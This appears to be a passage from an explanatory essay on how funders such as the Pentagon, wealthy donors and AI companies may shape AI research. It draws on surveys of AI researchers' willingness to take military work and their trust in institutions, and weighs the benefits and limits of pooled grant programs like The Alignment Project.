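Neither man was discussing researchers' independence, which a funder's lack of accountability can either reduce or protect. An unaccountable donor can drop a whole subject for private reasons, as Moskovitz did with digital minds, but he can also keep paying for research that voters or politicians dislike. Public control makes a funder more legitimate, but it doesn't necessarily make its grantees freer. American grant rules, for example, now give political appointees, who answer to an elected president, more power to end research they disapprove of.

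The lack of rival funders is a more direct threat, though it should shrink as people at Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation give more. Berger expects well under half of the new AI money to follow the advice of existing organizations such as his. Reich wants that share to be larger. He says that wealthy donors want to be effective, spend everything in their lifetimes and avoid hiring a large staff, but can usually manage only two of the three. Giving through an organization like Coefficient Giving lets them do all three. Reich, a well-known critic of big philanthropy, could therefore be steering donors toward the dominant grantmaker in the researchers' field.

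### What AI researchers and engineers told surveyors

The best-known survey on working for the Pentagon is reported in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In the spring of 2020, the three researchers emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American AI companies, and only 160 (4 percent) replied. The respondents resembled the wider group in location and size of employer, but nobody knows whether they had the same opinions.

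The main question was whether people felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on a Defense Department AI project. Of the 140 who answered, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent neutral and less than a quarter negative.

The purpose of the work made a large difference. Aiken and colleagues showed each person one of five contract descriptions at random. Eighty-six percent were willing to help predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, compared with 42 percent who were willing to work on headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. These groups had only 21 and 19 people, so the percentages represent about 18 and 8 people. The gap is still large enough to take seriously, and the pooled humanitarian and battlefield groups also differed significantly.

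Basic research was also more popular than applied research, although only 42 people answered that question. In a larger group of 133, a majority said they would be more willing if the money was for basic research only, and fewer said the same about looser limits on publication. When people explained in their own words why they might refuse, 59 percent mentioned doing harm. The second most common reason was constraints on research, including "[the] inability to publish results". These respondents seem to have worried about independence, but less than about what the military would do with their work.

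Aiken and colleagues also asked 75 people which organizations they trusted to develop AI in the public's interest. More than three quarters trusted their own employer at least a fair amount. Only a minority trusted American technology companies in general, and only a minority trusted the US military.

Baobao Zhang and colleagues found a similar distrust of militaries in a 2019 survey, published in 2021, of 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Respondents had little trust in national militaries, moderate trust in most Western technology companies and high trust in scientific and international organizations. Most opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, but they objected much less to work on military logistics.

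Both surveys are dated because they came before ChatGPT and before the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) is much newer and covers nine countries, but it is about the general public's support for military AI.

### Why trust and willingness don't measure influence

The CSET respondents all worked for American AI companies, and most of them trusted their own company but distrusted the industry, though their companies can't all be exceptions. People may know their own employer better, may have chosen it because they shared its values, or may have absorbed its view of itself. In the last case, high trust would be a sign of influence, and a survey that ranked funders by trust would rate the most influential ones as the least threatening.

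Willingness to accept a funder's money is just as hard to interpret. Suppose one engineer hates the military and refuses its grants, while another likes it and accepts them. The Pentagon has no influence over the first engineer's results, and it may not need any over the second's, because that engineer already favors the military. A third engineer, who takes the money reluctantly because nobody else is offering, may be under the most pressure, but a survey would count her as either negative or neutral.

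People who had worked on defense projects were more positive about them than people who hadn't. Experience may have corrected a prejudice, or people who already liked the military may have taken the jobs. The difference is also what one would expect from the slippery slope Kuipers describes, since his colleagues ended up comfortable with work they would once have refused. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years and compare what they studied before and after they took the money.

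Only 17 percent of respondents said they always knew the source of a project's funding. An engineer who doesn't know that the Pentagon paid for her project can't slant her conclusions to please it. But her manager, who does know, can still decide which projects exist, and the engineer's survey answers won't reveal that.

### Pooling the money

If every funder poses some threat, one remedy is to pool their money and have another organization distribute it. The Alignment Project, a grant program run by the UK's AI Security Institute, is a prominent attempt to do this. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the charity Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Britain and Canada.

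Pooled funding weakens a company's power to punish an individual researcher. OpenAI's $7.5 million is roughly a fifth of the pool. If OpenAI instead paid a researcher directly and disliked her paper, it could end her grant. As one of the pool's backers, it could only threaten to leave, which would cost the other grantees money too and might embarrass OpenAI if the reason became public. This protection works best if backers pay in advance and have no say in who gets the money.

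A backer can still influence the person who runs the pool. Suppose a field has ten topics and three funders who each dislike two topics, with no overlap. If the funders give separately, every topic has at least two possible sources of money. If they pool their money, a manager anxious to keep all three may avoid the six disliked topics and fund only the other four. This can happen without any funder complaining, and a rejected applicant has no other funder to try. A bolder manager would fund all ten, so the outcome depends largely on how secure she is.

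Pooling can also make influence harder to trace. A paper may acknowledge The Alignment Project without mentioning OpenAI, and an analyst who later sorts papers by funder could count the grant as civil government money. Meanwhile, the companies get credit for supporting independent research. Epoch AI's experience with FrontierMath suggests the easy precaution of naming every backer to applicants before they apply and again in every paper.

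The AI Security Institute, which manages The Alignment Project, also has its own interests. It belongs to the department whose minister told the Alan Turing Institute to put defense first, and a future minister could make a similar demand of the project. Money from companies and charities gives the institute some protection against government budget cuts, but not against a change in the government's instructions.

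Access to models and data is the hardest kind of support to pool. A company can give up control of cash by paying it into a common fund, but it usually keeps the power to switch off a model or refuse a request for data. A researcher with a grant from the fund would still need OpenAI's permission to test an unreleased OpenAI model.
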